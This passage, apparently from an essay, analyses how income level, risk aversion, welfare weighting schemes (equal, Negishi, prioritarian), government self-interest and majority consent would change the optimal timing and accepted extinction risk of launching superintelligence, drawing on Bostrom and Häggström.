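| Consumption today | Years of AI wanted, risk aversion 2 | Extinction risk accepted | Years of AI wanted, log utility | Extinction risk accepted |
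|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 11.4 | 11% | 47 | 37% |
| US average | 4.5 | 4% | 40 | 33% |
| Twice the US average | 0 | 0% | 33 | 28% |

With log utility, all three groups want decades of AI. With risk aversion of 2, the richest group wants none, while the poorest accepts an 11% chance that everyone dies. But the poorest group would also refuse AI if it raised their consumption by less than 2.5% a year.

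#### Welfare weights

A planner has to combine these preferences, and the welfare weights w in the planner's formula determine how. In a society divided equally between the richest and the poorest of these groups, the planner runs AI until

(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂) / (w₁c₁u₁′ + w₂c₂u₂′) = g/δ,

where u₁′ and u₂′ are each group's utility from one more unit of consumption. With risk aversion of 2, the poorer group starts with u = 5 and cu′ = 2, and the richer group with u = 6.5 and cu′ = 0.5. If the planner weights them equally, the left side starts at 11.5/2.5, or 4.6. This is below 10, so the planner runs AI for almost seven years and accepts a 6.5% risk of extinction.

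Many regional climate models instead use Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. Each region's weight is inversely proportional to the utility its people get from one more dollar, so an extra dollar adds the same amount to the planner's total wherever it goes. The planner therefore takes the existing distribution of income as given, which lets modelers study climate policy separately from redistribution. Without such weights, the planner would want to move large sums from rich countries to poor ones, and those transfers would dominate the model's results.

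In the AI example, Negishi weights are 0.25 for the poorer group and 4 for the richer one. The left side then starts at 27.25/2.5, or 10.9, so the planner stops at once. This planner has the same information about AI and people's preferences as the first, but counts a year of a rich person's life about 21 times as heavily as a year of a poor person's, because richer people would pay more to live longer.

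Negishi weights are useful for predicting what an efficient market would do, or for finding gains that countries could share without changing who is rich. But an economist who presents a result based on these weights as the best choice for humanity is making a moral judgment, even if the weights look like a technical detail.

Some philosophers would instead give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. If living past about 70 added little to a life, the young would have the most to lose, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom rejects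 that view because people might stay healthy for centuries after a successful launch.

#### Governments with interests of their own

Even if the weights were settled, a government might not use them. Economists in public choice, a field James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found, study officials as people with their own interests. Politicians want to win elections, agencies want larger budgets, and companies lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. A government strong enough to impose a planner's optimum could also impose a policy that suited its leaders better.

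Age alone could make a leader's choice differ from the public's. In the case where Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of 9.4 years for the average person, a leader with 15 years left to live who cared only about living longer would wait 2.5 years and launch at a 38% risk. Bostrom also worries that if the people with influence over a launch are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may prefer to wait, and the launch may never come. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant government or international body would not face that pressure.

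Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence, though he considers unanimous consent too much to require. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, many of the risks that Bostrom's planner accepts would not get majority consent.

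A vote would give people a say that a planner's calculation does not, but it would not remove the problem of weights. If two thirds of voters were in the poorer group from the earlier example, a majority could approve 11.4 years of AI. The remaining third would then face an 11% chance of death for gains they consider not worth any risk.
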